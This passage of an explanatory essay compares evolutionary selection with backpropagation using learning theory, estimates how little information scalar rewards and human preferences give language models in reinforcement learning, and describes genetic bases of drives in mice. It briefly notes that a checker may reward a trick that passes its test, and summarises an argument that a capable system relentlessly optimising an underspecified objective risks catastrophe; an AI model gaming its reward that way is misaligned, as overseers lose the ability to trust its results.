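The advantages of backpropagation over selection described so far are matters of degree. Computational learning theory, which studies what can be learned with limited data and time, offers a way to ask whether the two processes also differ in kind. Its results depend on the feedback a learner receives, so they can apply to both animal populations and neural networks.

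### Valiant's model of evolution

The computer scientist Leslie Valiant (2009), in *Evolvability*, asked which mechanisms selection can produce in a realistic time with a realistic population. In his model, an organism meets situations described by n inputs, each on or off. An input might record whether a certain protein is present in a cell. Each situation has a best response, yes or no, and the rule that gives the best response everywhere is the target, f. The genome encodes a rule of its own, r. The organism gains a point whenever r agrees with f and loses a point whenever they disagree. Its performance is the average number of points per situation:

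Perf(r) = Σ f(x) r(x) D(x)

Here yes counts as +1 and no as −1, and D(x) is the share of the time that situation x occurs. A perfect rule scores 1, and answering by coin toss scores 0 on average.

Each generation has three steps:

1. The current rule produces a limited number of mutants.
2. Each mutant goes through a limited number of experiences, which give it an average score.
3. If any mutants beat the current rule by a set margin, one of them replaces it. If none do, a rule that scores about the same takes over, possibly the old rule itself.

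"Limited" means that the numbers of mutants, experiences and generations can grow no faster than a polynomial in n and 1/ε, where ε is the acceptable shortfall in performance. For 100 inputs, the polynomial n² is 10,000, while the exponential 2^n is about 10^30. A class of targets is evolvable if, for every target in the class and from any starting rule, this process very probably reaches a performance above 1 − ε.

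Only the average score affects which mutant takes over. Valiant argues that this is because genes influence behaviour in ways too complicated for mutation to use the details of a particular experience.

### What an average score hides

Valiant proved that conjunctions, which output yes when every input in some set is on, are evolvable when all situations are equally common. He also showed that parities are not evolvable. A parity outputs yes when an odd number of the inputs in some set are on, like a hall light that any of several switches can toggle.

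The table shows the difference for three inputs, A, B and C, when the correct set is A and C. Each row gives the share of the eight possible situations in which a candidate agrees with the target.

| Inputs in the candidate's set | Agreement, conjunction | Agreement, parity |
|---|---|---|
| none | 25% | 50% |
| B | 50% | 50% |
| A, or C | 75% | 50% |
| A and B, or B and C | 75% | 50% |
| A, B and C | 87.5% | 50% |
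| A and C | 100% | 100% |

When the target is a conjunction, a candidate can earn partial credit before it has found the whole set of inputs. Even B, which doesn't belong in the set, is better than nothing at first, and a later mutation can swap it for the right input. When the target is parity, a candidate that has found A but not C is wrong whenever C is on, which is half the time. Every wrong candidate scores the same as random guessing, so selection can't favour one over another until a mutation happens to produce the whole set.

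With 100 inputs there are 2^100 possible sets, each with its own parity. A randomly chosen parity is almost certain to score 50%, so the score's entropy is only about 8×10^-29 bits. Rules that aren't parities also provide little information, because the squares of any rule's correlations with all 2^100 parities add up to at most 1. A rule can therefore have a correlation of 0.01 or more with at most 10,000 parities. If a population can't detect smaller correlations, each mutant tests at most 10,000 parities, and ruling out half of them all would take about 6×10^25 mutants.

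Learning parity needs little data and little computation if the learner sees each example separately. In the three-input case, suppose the answer is yes when only A is on, yes when A and B are on, and yes when B and C are on. The first example shows that A is in the set. The second shows that B is not, since turning it on didn't change the answer, so the third shows that C is. Each answer to a random example gives one bit, and for 100 inputs, about 102 random examples are enough on average. A computer can then find the set by solving a system of simple equations.

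Valiant concedes that parities may seem biologically unnatural, and replies that his theory predicts exactly that.

### Feldman's theorem

Vitaly Feldman proved in 2008 that evolution in Valiant's model can efficiently reach exactly the targets that a learner can efficiently find by testing rules. The learner never sees an example, but it can propose any rule and find out, to within a small error, how well the rule agrees with the target on average.

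The learner's questions are called correlational statistical queries. Formally, each one is a function g with values between −1 and 1, and the answer is any number v for which

|v − E[f(x) g(x)]| ≤ τ

where E is the average over situations and the tolerance τ can't be exponentially small. In the form given by *Robust Learning under Strong Noise via SQs* (2020), the theorem states that a class of targets is evolvable over a distribution of situations if and only if it is learnable from such queries over that distribution.

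One half of the proof is straightforward, because a mutant's fitness is the answer to a correlational query about its own behaviour. For the other half, Feldman designed mutations that roughly correspond to the learner's queries. Each mutation adds a little of the queried function g to the organism's behaviour and spreads only if g agrees with the target well enough, so the genome accumulates a record of the answers. This construction requires genomes and mutations built around a learning algorithm, and real ones are presumably nothing like that. The theorem is therefore more informative about what evolution can't do. If a target can't be learned from average scores, no arrangement of genes will let organisms evolve it. *Evolution with Drifting Targets* (2010) extends the equivalence to targets that change gradually.

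Evolution can learn less if it has to succeed regardless of how common each situation is. Feldman proved in *Distribution-Independent Evolvability of Linear Threshold Functions* (2011) that even conjunctions are then not evolvable. Varun Kanade notes in *Computational Bottlenecks for Evolvability* (2011) that rules that compare a weighted sum of the evidence with a threshold are not evolvable either.

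Correlational queries give a learner less information than statistical queries, a broader type of question that Michael Kearns introduced. With statistical queries, a learner can find out how often any combination of inputs and correct answer occurs. To find a conjunction, it can ask how often A is off while the correct answer is yes. If that never happens, A can go into the conjunction. A correlational query gives only the difference between that frequency and how often A is off while the correct answer is no. A difference of −0.3 could come from frequencies of 0 and 0.3, in which case A can go in, or 0.1 and 0.4, in which case it can't.

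These results depend on how responses are scored. Feldman later found that evolution can learn anything that can be learned efficiently from statistical queries, if responses can fall between yes and no and fitness is not a linear function of the error. This doesn't help with parity, which Kearns had proved can't be learned efficiently from statistical queries.

### Recombination saves generations

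In Valiant's model each organism has one parent. Kanade added a second, and *Statistical Queries and Statistical Algorithms* (2020) states his result. An asexual lineage is like a learner who asks one question at a time. A sexual population, which can combine changes that arose in different animals, is like a team of learners who ask many questions at once and share the answers after each round. If the team needs T rounds, recombination can produce the target in

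O(T log²(n/ε))

generations, where O means "up to a constant factor".

If the team can ask everything in a single round and ε is 0.01, going from 1,000 inputs to a million multiplies the bound by only about 2.6, while a lineage that settled one input at a time would need a thousand times as many generations. If each question depends on the answer to the previous one, as in Worden's example of a sense organ built in stages, T is large and recombination saves much less.

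Recombination does not enlarge the class of evolvable targets, because a single learner could make all the queries of a team of learners in turn, and the total would still be polynomial. A sexual population can add many more bits per generation than an asexual one, but neither can find a hidden parity.

### Gradient descent on averages

Gradient descent often works with averages as well. If the loss is half the squared error, its derivative for a weight θ, averaged over all examples, is

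E[N(x) ∂N(x)/∂θ] − E[y ∂N(x)/∂θ]

where N(x) is the network's output and y the correct answer. Only the second term contains the correct answer, and it is a correlational query in which g is the derivative of the network's output. As *On the hardness of learning under symmetries* (2024) explains, one such query for each parameter is enough to estimate the gradient. *Neural Networks can Learn Representations with Gradient Descent* (2022) accordingly includes gradient descent with squared loss among the correlational learners.

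Each training step for a network with a billion weights therefore amounts to a billion correlational queries, while testing a mutant in Valiant's model amounts to one. This is an enormous practical advantage, but it doesn't solve the parity problem. The 6×10^25 queries needed for 100 inputs would still take about 6×10^16 steps. *Provable limitations of deep learning* (2018) describes earlier work showing that a network's gradient is almost the same whichever parity is the target. It also describes experiments in which training failed, as that result would suggest.

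The first term in the formula does not contain the correct answer, but it depends on how common each situation is, which correlational queries leave out. Abbe, Kamath and colleagues (2021) prove in *On the Power of Differentiable Learning versus PAC and SQ Learning* that gradient descent on yes-or-no targets can imitate any method that uses statistical queries, whatever the size of the batches. Gradient descent can therefore learn conjunctions over all distributions even from averaged gradients, which Valiant's form of evolution can't do.

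### Batch size and precision

Gradient descent can learn more than this when it updates the weights after every example. Abbe and Sandon (2020) proved in *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* that it can then learn anything that any efficient method can learn from examples, including parity. It can't do this with noisy gradients averaged over all the data.

Abbe and colleagues then studied the range between these extremes. In a batch of b examples, each one contributes 1/b of the average gradient. If the computer rounds the gradient much more finely than that, a single example leaves a visible trace. If it rounds too coarsely, the trace disappears. Let ρ be the size of the rounding steps, with every derivative limited to between −1 and 1. They prove that:

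- if bρ < 1/8, gradient descent is as powerful as learning from individual examples;
- if bρ² > C log(Tp/δ), it can do no more than statistical queries, where T is the number of steps, p the number of weights, δ a small allowance for extra error and C a constant.

With ρ = 1/256, the first result covers batches of fewer than 32 examples. For a billion weights, a million steps and δ = 0.01, the second applies only to batches of more than about 2.6 million × C examples, where C is an unspecified constant. The theorem does not cover the wide range of batch sizes between these limits.

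The proof of the first result includes a procedure for extracting one example from averages:

1. Ask what share of a batch fits a partial description, such as "A is on". If the rounding is fine enough, this gives the exact number of examples.
2. If several examples fit, make the description more specific and draw a new batch. If none fit, just draw a new batch.
3. When exactly one example fits, read off its remaining inputs and its correct answer from other queries on the same batch.

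The last step needs many measurements of the same examples at once, which the derivatives for different weights can provide. Abbe and colleagues contrast this with Yang's earlier proof that a learner limited to one yes-or-no query per batch remains weaker even if the answers are exact. In Valiant's model, each mutant similarly gets a single score from its own set of experiences. This contrast is the best theoretical support for the third premise. Separate corrections for every weight can preserve information that is lost in a fitness score, although they can't contain more than the examples do.

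The networks in these proofs are highly artificial. Their starting weights contain a complete learning algorithm, and gradient descent feeds it data, so the result doesn't show that ordinary networks learn parities. Some evidence suggests that more conventional networks can also go beyond correlational queries. *Neural network learns low-dimensional polynomials with SGD near the information-theoretic limit* (2024) considers targets whose answers are numbers. With a large enough step size, the first step on an example stores a trace of its answer in the weights. When the same example is used again, the network's output already depends on that answer, so the second gradient contains a transformed version of the answer that a correlational query could not provide.

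The targets in that work depend on only one direction among d inputs, and the information exponent, p, measures how hard that direction is to detect from simple averages. A correlational learner is expected to need roughly d^(p/2) examples. For d = 1,000 and p = 4, that is a million, ignoring constants. Gradient descent that reuses its examples comes close to the theoretical minimum number of examples, which is proportional to d.

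### From hidden parities to animals

The theorems concern how the resources needed grow for the hardest targets in a class, and typical cases can be very different. A parity of just two inputs out of 100 is easy to evolve, since there are only 4,950 pairs to try. A polynomial bound can also be too large to be useful. For ten inputs and ε = 0.1, Valiant's proof for conjunctions tests each mutant on about 35 trillion experiences (if the proof's unspecified constant is 1), although ten inputs have only 1,024 combinations. The number is this large because Valiant was only trying to prove that it grows polynomially.

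Valiant's target is also a rule that the genome has to encode. A brain receives individual examples during its lifetime, so in principle an animal could learn a parity function that its ancestors could never have evolved. Selection would only have to supply the learning method, which is the same whichever inputs matter, and better learners would have higher average fitness. Valiant notes that both evolution and individual learning shape behaviour. The limits on evolvability apply to what animals inherit and don't restrict what they can learn using an inherited method.

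These models don't represent values. Two organisms that respond in the same way get the same score, whatever motivates them, and the results on gradient descent likewise concern only whether a network gives the right answers. The theorems show that feedback about single examples can support strictly more learning than average fitness can. But this matters only for targets where being partly right doesn't raise average fitness, and many motives are probably not like that. An animal that is slightly attached to its young already leaves more surviving offspring than one that ignores them, so selection can favour slight attachment, just as it can favour a partly correct conjunction. Gradient descent may still learn such a motive much faster, but the theorems give no reason to think that selection couldn't produce it.

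## How much a scalar reward tells a learner

In pre-training, a language model predicts existing text, and the text supplies the correct next token at each step. When developers later train the model to solve problems or to please users, they often use reinforcement learning. The model produces a complete answer and receives a scalar reward, a single number that scores the whole answer. This reward resembles a fitness score, although backpropagation still turns it into a change in every weight.

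### From prompt to update

The usual method is a policy gradient, which makes the actions of well-rewarded episodes more probable. In GRPO, the version that researchers have compared with evolution strategies, one training step works like this:

1. The model receives a prompt, such as a maths problem.
2. It writes several answers, choosing each token at random according to its own probabilities.
3. A checker gives each answer a reward of 1 if the final result is right and 0 if it is wrong.
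4. The computer subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the answer's advantage, A.
5. Backpropagation computes the changes to the weights that would make each answer's tokens more probable. The computer multiplies these changes by A and applies a small fraction of them.

For a single answer, the update is proportional to

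A × Σ ∇ log π(y_t | x, y_1 … y_(t−1))

where π is the probability that the model gave to token y_t after the prompt x and the earlier tokens, and ∇ stands for the derivatives with respect to all the weights. If two answers out of eight pass, each right answer has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the weights don't change. At a pass rate of 1%, this happens to about 92% of groups.

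Every token in an answer gets the same advantage. *From Generic Correlation to Input-Specific Credit in On-Policy Self Distillation* (2026) calls this a mismatch, because the update works token by token while the score covers the whole answer. An answer that sets up a problem correctly and slips in the last step therefore loses probability at the good steps too, as Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?*

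A failing score also doesn't identify the right answer. Suppose the answer to a question is one word, "blue", and the model gives "blue" a probability of 0.2, "green" 0.5 and "red" 0.3. If a training text contains the right word, gradient descent raises the model's internal score for "blue" by 0.8 and lowers the scores for "green" and "red" by 0.5 and 0.3. If the model instead guesses "green" and gets an advantage of −1, the internal score for "green" again falls by 0.5, but the one for "blue" rises by only 0.2, while the one for "red", which is also wrong, rises by 0.3.

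### The entropy of the pass rate

Let p be the pass rate, the model's chance of answering correctly. On average, a verdict conveys at most its entropy,

H(p) = −p log2 p − (1 − p) log2(1 − p)

bits. If someone instead shows the model the right answer, to which it had given a probability of p, that conveys −log2 p bits.

| Pass rate | Average bits from a verdict | Bits from the right answer |
|---|---|---|
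| 1 in 100,000 | 0.00018 | 16.6 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.011 | 10.0 |
| 1 in 10 | 0.47 | 3.3 |
| 1 in 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 9 in 10 | 0.47 | 0.15 |

An untrained model guessing among 100,000 possible tokens is in the top row. A pass conveys 16.6 bits, but the model needs about 300,000 attempts for a 95% chance of getting one. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) describes the same bottleneck for longer answers. A model that gives the target almost no probability may never produce it, and so may never receive a reward.

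How much this matters depends on how long a learner stays at low pass rates. If every tenfold rise in p took the same amount of compute, a model that started in the top row would spend most of its training where a verdict yields less than half a bit. This is only an assumption, since scaling laws usually describe how the loss falls rather than how pass rates rise. Going from 90% to 99% correct is also a tenfold improvement when measured by error rate.

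The theory also suggests training on problems that the model solves about half the time. Singh and colleagues tested this by predicting the model's success rate on 24 candidate prompts and training mainly on those with predicted rates nearest ½. With the same number of generated tokens, accuracy rose by 1.7 percentage points on one small model and 0.8 on another. These gains are modest, and ordinary GRPO with twice the initial learning rate came within half a point of them.

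### Comparing a verdict with an answer

When there is only one right answer, a verdict can't give the learner more information than that answer, because anyone who knows the answer and the guess can work out the verdict. This holds even when the model is usually correct, although the bottom row of the table seems to show otherwise.

The two columns measure different things. The verdict's column is an entropy, which averages over passes and fails, while the other is the surprisal of one outcome, that the answer with probability p is right. A fair comparison averages both over all the answers the model considers possible.

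Suppose there are two possible answers, with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. Seeing the right answer yields 0.15 bits if it is the likelier one and 3.3 bits if it is the other, or 0.47 bits on average. A verdict on a guess also yields 0.47 bits on average, because rejecting one of two answers reveals the other. With three possible answers, at 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, seeing the right one yields 1.49 bits on average, while a verdict on a sampled guess yields 0.91. With 100,000 equally likely answers, the averages are 16.6 and 0.00018 bits, so the correction doesn't affect the top row.

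If many answers are acceptable, the learner can occasionally get information from a verdict that a demonstration doesn't provide, such as that a particular alternative is unacceptable. If a developer finds demonstrations by sampling from the model, each one takes 100,000 attempts on average at the lowest pass rate in the table. Its 16.6 bits then come to about 0.00017 bits per attempt, which is no more than a verdict provides.

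### Bits per episode and per token

According to *LoRA Without Regret* (John Schulman and Thinking Machines Lab, 2025), supervised learning arguably provides bits in proportion to the number of tokens in an episode, while a policy gradient provides about one bit per episode, whatever its length. For answers thousands of tokens long, reinforcement learning therefore absorbs about a thousand times less information per token than supervised learning.

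They tested whether a small adapter could therefore match training of the full network. Training on about 10,000 maths problems with 32 answers each yields at most 320,000 bits, or 40 kilobytes. The smallest standard LoRA adapter for a model with 8 billion weights has 3 million weights, which should be more than enough, and adapters of this size did match full training. By the same count, the 5.3 million episodes that trained the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Zero conveyed at most 5.3 million bits. At two bits per weight, an adapter with 3 million weights could hold 6 million bits.

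In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025), Toby Ord compares how much information a model gains in training with the computing used to gain it. He estimates that pre-training provides up to 16 bits per token at the start and about 3 bits per token for most of the run. A reasoning model may write more than 10,000 tokens before it receives a reward, so it gains less than 0.0001 bits per token. On tasks that take a million tokens, it gains less than a millionth of a bit per token.

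Ord checks his figure of 3 bits per token against GPT-4, assuming it had 10^12 weights of about 30 bits each and learned from 10^13 tokens. That gives 3 bits of storage per token. However, trained networks have stored only about two to four bits per weight in experiments, which would leave GPT-4 room for 0.2 to 0.4 bits per token. The gap between pre-training and reinforcement learning remains enormous, but most of the information pre-training offers can't have stayed in the weights. Thinking Machines Lab also uses a lower figure than Ord for the text itself, around one bit per token.

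Ord stresses that these are upper limits and that a model may learn less. He also notes that whether a task succeeded is nearly always relevant, while the exact wording of a hasty internet comment hardly ever is. He guesses that reinforcement learning can still make a model very good at the tasks it trains on, but that the shortage of information makes its abilities less broad.

### Whether a long gradient gets around the limit

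A common objection to these counts is that the gradient might carry thousands of bits, because it has a number for every weight and sums thousands of terms, one for each token. When the text is fixed, a gradient with many numbers does not necessarily carry many bits. Here the model generates the text by random sampling, so this reply to the objection needs another step.

Schulman and the lab supply it. The gradient is G = S × A, where S adds up the derivatives for the sampled answer. Let R be the unknown rule that determines which answers pass. Once the weights and the training history are known, S depends only on the model's random choices, so it is independent of R. The data processing inequality then gives

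I(G; R) ≤ I(S, A; R) = I(A; R | S) ≤ H(A)

If the advantage can take B different values, the gradient conveys at most log2 B bits about R, however many weights the network has.

The objection is still partly right, because someone who saw the whole gradient could perhaps reconstruct much of the sampled answer, which may amount to thousands of bits. But the model drew that answer from its own probabilities, so the extra bits describe its random choices rather than what the developers want.

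For a group of answers, the limit can be lower than one bit each. If a problem has one right result and eight answers give eight different results, at most one can pass. The verdicts then have nine possible patterns, so they convey at most log2 9, or about 3.2 bits, in total.

However, the proof covers only information about the scoring rule, and an episode can also provide other information. Suppose a model acting as an agent opens a file, finds a random ten-digit number, writes it down and gets a reward. The update makes those digits more probable, so it can carry up to 33 bits about the file even though the reward is only one bit. A model that writes only from memory has no outside source of information, which is consistent with GRPO's failure to store the random two-digit codes. Thinking Machines Lab adds that the one-bit limit may apply only to policy gradients. Other kinds of reinforcement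 learning, which train a model to predict everything it observes, could extract far more from each episode.

### Learning from a few bytes

*Empirically Validating the Information-Theoretic Gap Between SL and RL* tests the theory by training a small network to memorise one number between 1 and N. When shown the number, the network learned it in two episodes, regardless of N. When its only feedback was a right-or-wrong reward, it needed 19 episodes for N = 10, 129 for N = 100 and 599 for N = 500.

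The write-up fits these results with N^0.89 and suggests that the network did slightly better than blind search. That advantage may not be real, because about ten episodes of overhead plus 1.2 episodes for each possible number fits nearly as well. Under either fit, the results support H(p) bits per verdict rather than always one bit. If each verdict yielded a full bit, seven would be enough for N = 100, but at a pass rate of 1 in 100 each yields only 0.08 bits. An extension of the test to language models in the same project was inconclusive because only 3 of 120 runs converged.

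*Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) froze a Qwen model with about 7.6 billion weights and let training adjust only a few numbers. Each number controls the strength of one fixed, random pattern of changes spread across the network. The paper trained the model on GSM8K, a set of 7,500 school maths problems, either with GRPO or on written solutions.

| Numbers trained | Size at 16 bits each | GRPO | Written solutions |
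|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 76% | 76% |
| 13 | 26 bytes | 91% | 83% |
| 120 | 240 bytes | 95% | 84% |

Training made three passes over the problems, with four answers per problem in each pass. This produced 90,000 verdicts, which carried at most 90,000 bits in total. Whatever the smallest version learned from GRPO had to fit into 208 bits. Training on written solutions worked best with at least a million trainable parameters.

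The 15-point gain may exaggerate how much the model learned about mathematics. In a second set of experiments, with a different training set and prompt format, the same model scored 88.2% on GSM8K before training, and training 13 numbers raised this only to 91.8%. Some of the original gain may therefore have come from changes in how the model presented its answers. But training 13 numbers also raised the average score on six tests, most of them harder than GSM8K, from 40.3% to 50.1%. Training 196 numbers raised it to 53.2%, and training the whole network raised it to 55.2%.

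Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues suspect that the knowledge was already in the model and that training only had to change the style of its answers, for example by making them longer. They also found that Llama models needed about ten times as many adjustable numbers as Qwen models, perhaps because Qwen's pre-training data included similar problems. They tested the models only on mathematics.

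Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, trained a model with ordinary reinforcement learning, taught a second version with very few adjustable numbers to imitate it, and then rounded those numbers. The compressed version kept 84% to 97% of the first model's performance in mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries. The target size was a few kilobytes, less than a five-hundredth of the smallest standard adapter, according to Bridgewater AIA Labs' account of the same work, *Provable Generalization Bounds for RLVR at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026). A few kilobytes can therefore express most of the improvement, but the original training may have absorbed more information than that.

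### Why so few bits can go so far

Reinforcement learning greatly improves pretrained models despite providing so little information. One hypothesis is that nearly all of this information is relevant, because the reward depends only on whether the task succeeded. Most of the bits in a written solution encode wording that has little to do with success, and the training method can't distinguish them from the bits that matter.

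Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues offer a version of this hypothesis to explain their own results. Only the features of an answer that matter for success correlate with the reward, so when the model writes fresh answers repeatedly, the useful signal adds up while the rest tends to cancel. A fixed written solution doesn't mark which of its features matter, so training on it pushes the network to learn them all, and 13 adjustable numbers are too few for that.

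The arithmetic also makes the hypothesis plausible. Suppose one in a thousand of a model's answers uses a method that works. Selecting that method takes log2 1,000, or about ten bits, while describing it from scratch could take many thousands. Pre-training has already supplied most of that information. If so, reinforcement learning works well when the model already shows the desired behaviour occasionally, but it would be hopeless for teaching a language to an untrained network.

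None of these experiments isolates relevance as the cause. The written solutions came from outside the model, and Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues note that training on the model's own answers might give different results. The hypothesis also assumes that the verdict measures what the developers want, but a checker may reward a trick that passes its test.

### What 100,000 preferences can convey

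No program can check honesty or kindness the way one can check arithmetic, so developers often ask people which of two answers they prefer. The developers then train a second network, the reward model, to predict these choices, and use its scores as rewards for the language model.

Each choice has two possible outcomes, so 100,000 choices carry at most 100,000 bits, or 12.5 kilobytes. That is 1/600 of Yudkowsky's 7.5-megabyte estimate for the genetic wiring of the brain, though his estimate covers far more than values. The choices carry less information if they are predictable or unreliable. If a model could already predict them with well-calibrated 90% confidence, they would yield about 5.9 kilobytes. If the raters picked the answer they really preferred only 75% of the time, with errors occurring at random, the data would contain at most 2.4 kilobytes about their real preferences, even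 if the model could not predict the choices in advance.

The reward model can score ten million answers without adding to this total, because it has learned about the raters' wishes only from their choices and its earlier training. *Extreme Region Policy Distillation* (2026) describes direct preference optimisation, a method that turns pairwise choices into a separate reward for every token. This assigns credit more finely, but the rewards still come from the same 12.5 kilobytes of choices.

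Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, argue that an objective that judges outcomes would need far more information to be safe in the hands of a very capable system. They prove that, under certain assumptions,

I(r\*; r̂) ≥ (1/a) × [v log2(v/u) + (1 − v) log2((1 − v)/(1 − u))]

Here r\* is what the designer really wants, and r̂ is the objective the system pursues. A result below v counts as catastrophic, and u is roughly what the system would achieve by pursuing an objective unrelated to anyone's wishes. The best average chance a capable system has of bringing about any one outcome is a. This matters because any one safe outcome may turn out to be impossible, so the objective has to identify many of them.

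For example, with v = 0.5 and u = 0.001, the bracket is about 4 bits. If a is one in a million, the objective needs at least 4 million bits, 40 times what 100,000 preferences can supply. If a is one in a billion, it needs at least 4 billion bits, or 500 megabytes.

The result depends heavily on the assumptions that the system maximises its objective perfectly and that learning the value of one outcome reveals nothing about any other. A pretrained model doesn't start out that ignorant. Marklund and colleagues reply that generalising between similar outcomes wouldn't help much, but their example assumes that a group of similar outcomes is no easier to attain than a single member. If "the world stays roughly as it is" counts as one group, a capable system can nearly always attain it, so a is close to 1 and the bound falls to about 4 bits. They also prove, under a further condition, that any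 amount of information above zero can make a system useful if it optimises gently enough. The theorem is best read as a warning about optimising relentlessly for a goal specified in little detail, not as an estimate of how many preferences a chatbot needs.

### Denser feedback

Developers can give more feedback than one number per answer. Pass/fail labels provide up to one bit per step, so labelling ten steps in each of 100,000 answers could provide up to 125 kilobytes. A person who marks each step adds new judgements. A popular automatic method instead has the model finish its answer several times from each intermediate point and counts how often it succeeds. This produces more results from the same checker, but takes considerable computation.

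Singh and colleagues measured this overhead on small models solving maths problems. The extra continuations made up 91% of all generated tokens. With the same number of updates, training with step scores did 1.5 percentage points better than ordinary GRPO. With the same number of tokens, ordinary GRPO made 584 updates, compared with 50 for training with step scores, and did 14.3 points better. With the same training time, ordinary GRPO did 7.8 points better.

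Assigning credit more precisely can help a learner even when it adds no new information. *Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens* (2026) covers tasks with several rewards, such as one for correct format and one for a correct result. Across three tasks and six models, assigning each reward to the tokens it depends on gave better average performance than spreading the same rewards over all tokens. On database queries, it also beat training with a teacher that had seen a full reference solution.

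More informative rewards can also make learning worse. In the number-memorising study, a reward based on the distance to the target gave enough information, in principle, to find it within a few guesses, but the network took 7,004 episodes for N = 10 and failed to finish within 10,000 for the larger ranges. The write-up attributes this to the network settling on guesses that earned partial credit, but reports no test of that explanation.

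Written feedback can carry much more information than a scalar reward. *STRIDE* (2026) notes that answers with completely different mistakes can receive the same reward, so the reward doesn't show where or why the reasoning failed. A program's error message can show both. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) recommends having the model read such feedback and then act as its own teacher, so that every token gets its own correction.

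In distillation, a student network learns to match a teacher's probabilities for every token. Zhu and colleagues found that their very small updates produced about 10% more reward with distillation than with direct reinforcement learning over the same number of steps. But their teacher had learned the task from ordinary rewards, so the student couldn't learn more than the teacher had about what the checker rewarded.

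Demonstrations contain more bits than preferences. At about one bit per token, 10,000 demonstrations of 500 tokens contain 625 kilobytes, 50 times the most that the 100,000 choices could contain. But only a small fraction of those bits may concern values. If one in a million of the model's own answers would have been acceptable, an acceptable demonstration provides about 20 bits on what counts as acceptable. The other 480 bits mostly concern which acceptable answer the demonstrator wrote.

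Written principles are at the opposite extreme, since a document of 10,000 tokens contains only 1.25 kilobytes at the same rate. The word "honest" takes few bits to transmit because the model has already learned from human text how people use it. A model can grade millions of answers against the document, but its verdicts add no information about the authors' wishes beyond what the document contains and what the grader already knew. If the grader takes "honest" to mean "polite", every verdict can repeat the mistake.

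## How a small genome builds specific drives

A genome can't specify a drive in words, as developers do when they tell a language model to be "honest", because an embryo's brain hasn't learned any concepts yet. Animals still have specific drives, and biologists can trace much of the path from genes to behaviour for some of these drives.

### From a gene to a drink of water

Nearly all of a mouse's cells carry the same genes and differ mainly in which ones are active. Some genes make transcription factors, proteins that switch other genes on or off. A particular set of transcription factors can start a young neuron developing into one cell type rather than another. At least 16,000 genes are active in the human brain, in combinations that vary between cell types (Zimmer 2023, *New York Times*).

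Some of the active genes encode the surface proteins that act as labels when neurons connect. In the fruit fly's sense of smell, about 50 classes of sensory neuron each connect to their own class of partner. Hong, Mosca and Luo (2012), in *Teneurins instruct synaptic partner matching in an olfactory map*, found that some pairs of partners carry high levels of the same surface protein. When they induced production of that protein in neurons that don't normally connect, those neurons formed connections with each other.

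The finished circuit then turns a cue into behaviour. In mice, the cue for thirst reaches the subfornical organ, a small structure deep in the brain whose neurons can sense the blood's composition. Oka, Ye and Zuker (2015), in *Thirst driving and suppressing signals encoded by distinct neural populations in the brain*, found two groups of neurons there with different active genes. They gave one group or the other a light-sensitive protein so that a laser could switch the cells on.

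Switching on the first group, whose cells contain the transcription factor ETV-1, made mice drink intensely even when they had already drunk all the water they wanted. Drinking started as soon as the laser came on, stopped when it went off, and was specific to water. Switching on the second group kept even thirsty mice from drinking much. The experiment shows what the cells do, but not which surface labels guided their connections.

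A circuit can trigger an action directly, or it can produce a pleasant or unpleasant signal that the rest of the brain learns from. Loneliness in mice appears to involve an unpleasant signal. Matthews, Nieh and colleagues (2016), in *Dorsal Raphe Dopamine Neurons Represent the Experience of Social Isolation*, studied a group of neurons in the brainstem. A day alone changed the connections onto these neurons. When the experimenters activated the neurons with light, mice became more interested in other mice, but they also avoided the place where it had happened. When the experimenters silenced the neurons, mice that had been alone no longer showed the usual burst of sociability when they met other mice. Catherine Dulac's laboratory later found neurons that become active during isolation, and others that become active on reunion, in the hypothalamus, a brain region that regulates bodily needs.

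### Crossing a digger with a non-digger

Stimulating cells shows which ones produce a drive, but not which inherited differences change it. To find those differences, geneticists cross two species that behave differently. The hybrids' descendants each inherit a different mixture of the two genomes, so geneticists can look for stretches of DNA that correlate with the behaviour.

Mice of the genus *Peromyscus* dig their own species' style of burrow even when foster mothers raise them, which makes them well suited to studying how genes shape a specific behaviour. The oldfield mouse digs a long entrance tunnel and an escape tunnel, while its close relative, the deer mouse *Peromyscus maniculatus*, digs a short burrow with no escape tunnel. Weber, Peterson and Hoekstra (2013), in *Discrete genetic modules are responsible for complex burrow evolution in Peromyscus mice*, crossed the two species.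 First-generation hybrids dug like oldfield mice. They then mated the hybrids with deer mice and tested about 270 of the offspring. Three regions of the genome affected the length of the entrance tunnel, and a fourth affected whether the mouse dug an escape tunnel.

Bendesky and colleagues (2017) used the same two species in *The genetic basis of parental care evolution in monogamous mice*. Oldfield mice are monogamous and both parents look after the young, while deer mice are promiscuous and the fathers do much less. In about 770 second-generation hybrids, 12 regions of the genome affected parental care, eight of them differently in males and females. Some affected care in general and others only one activity, such as building a nest.

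One of the regions linked to nest building contains the gene for vasopressin, a signalling molecule. The species that builds poorer nests has more vasopressin in its hypothalamus. Giving mice vasopressin reduced their nest building without affecting their other parental behaviour. Changing the amount of one molecule can therefore adjust one part of a complicated drive.

These crosses can make drives look genetically simpler than they are. They detect only differences between two closely related species, both of which already dig and care for young. Each genomic region they identify may also contain many genes, and a few hundred animals are too few to reveal genes with very small effects. The crosses show that selection can adjust an existing drive by changing a few parts of the genome, but they provide little evidence of how many parts it took to build the drive.

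### Steering and learning

In *Intro to brain-like-AGI safety*, last revised in January 2026, Steven Byrnes fits such drives into a model that divides the whole brain into a learning subsystem and a steering subsystem. The learning subsystem consists of the cortex, striatum, cerebellum, hippocampus and some other areas, and makes up over 90% of the brain's volume. On his account, it starts with innate learning rules but random connection strengths, so its early output is useless and improves only with experience. The steering subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, contains innate reactions rather than learning from scratch, and it supplies the signals that train the learning subsystem.

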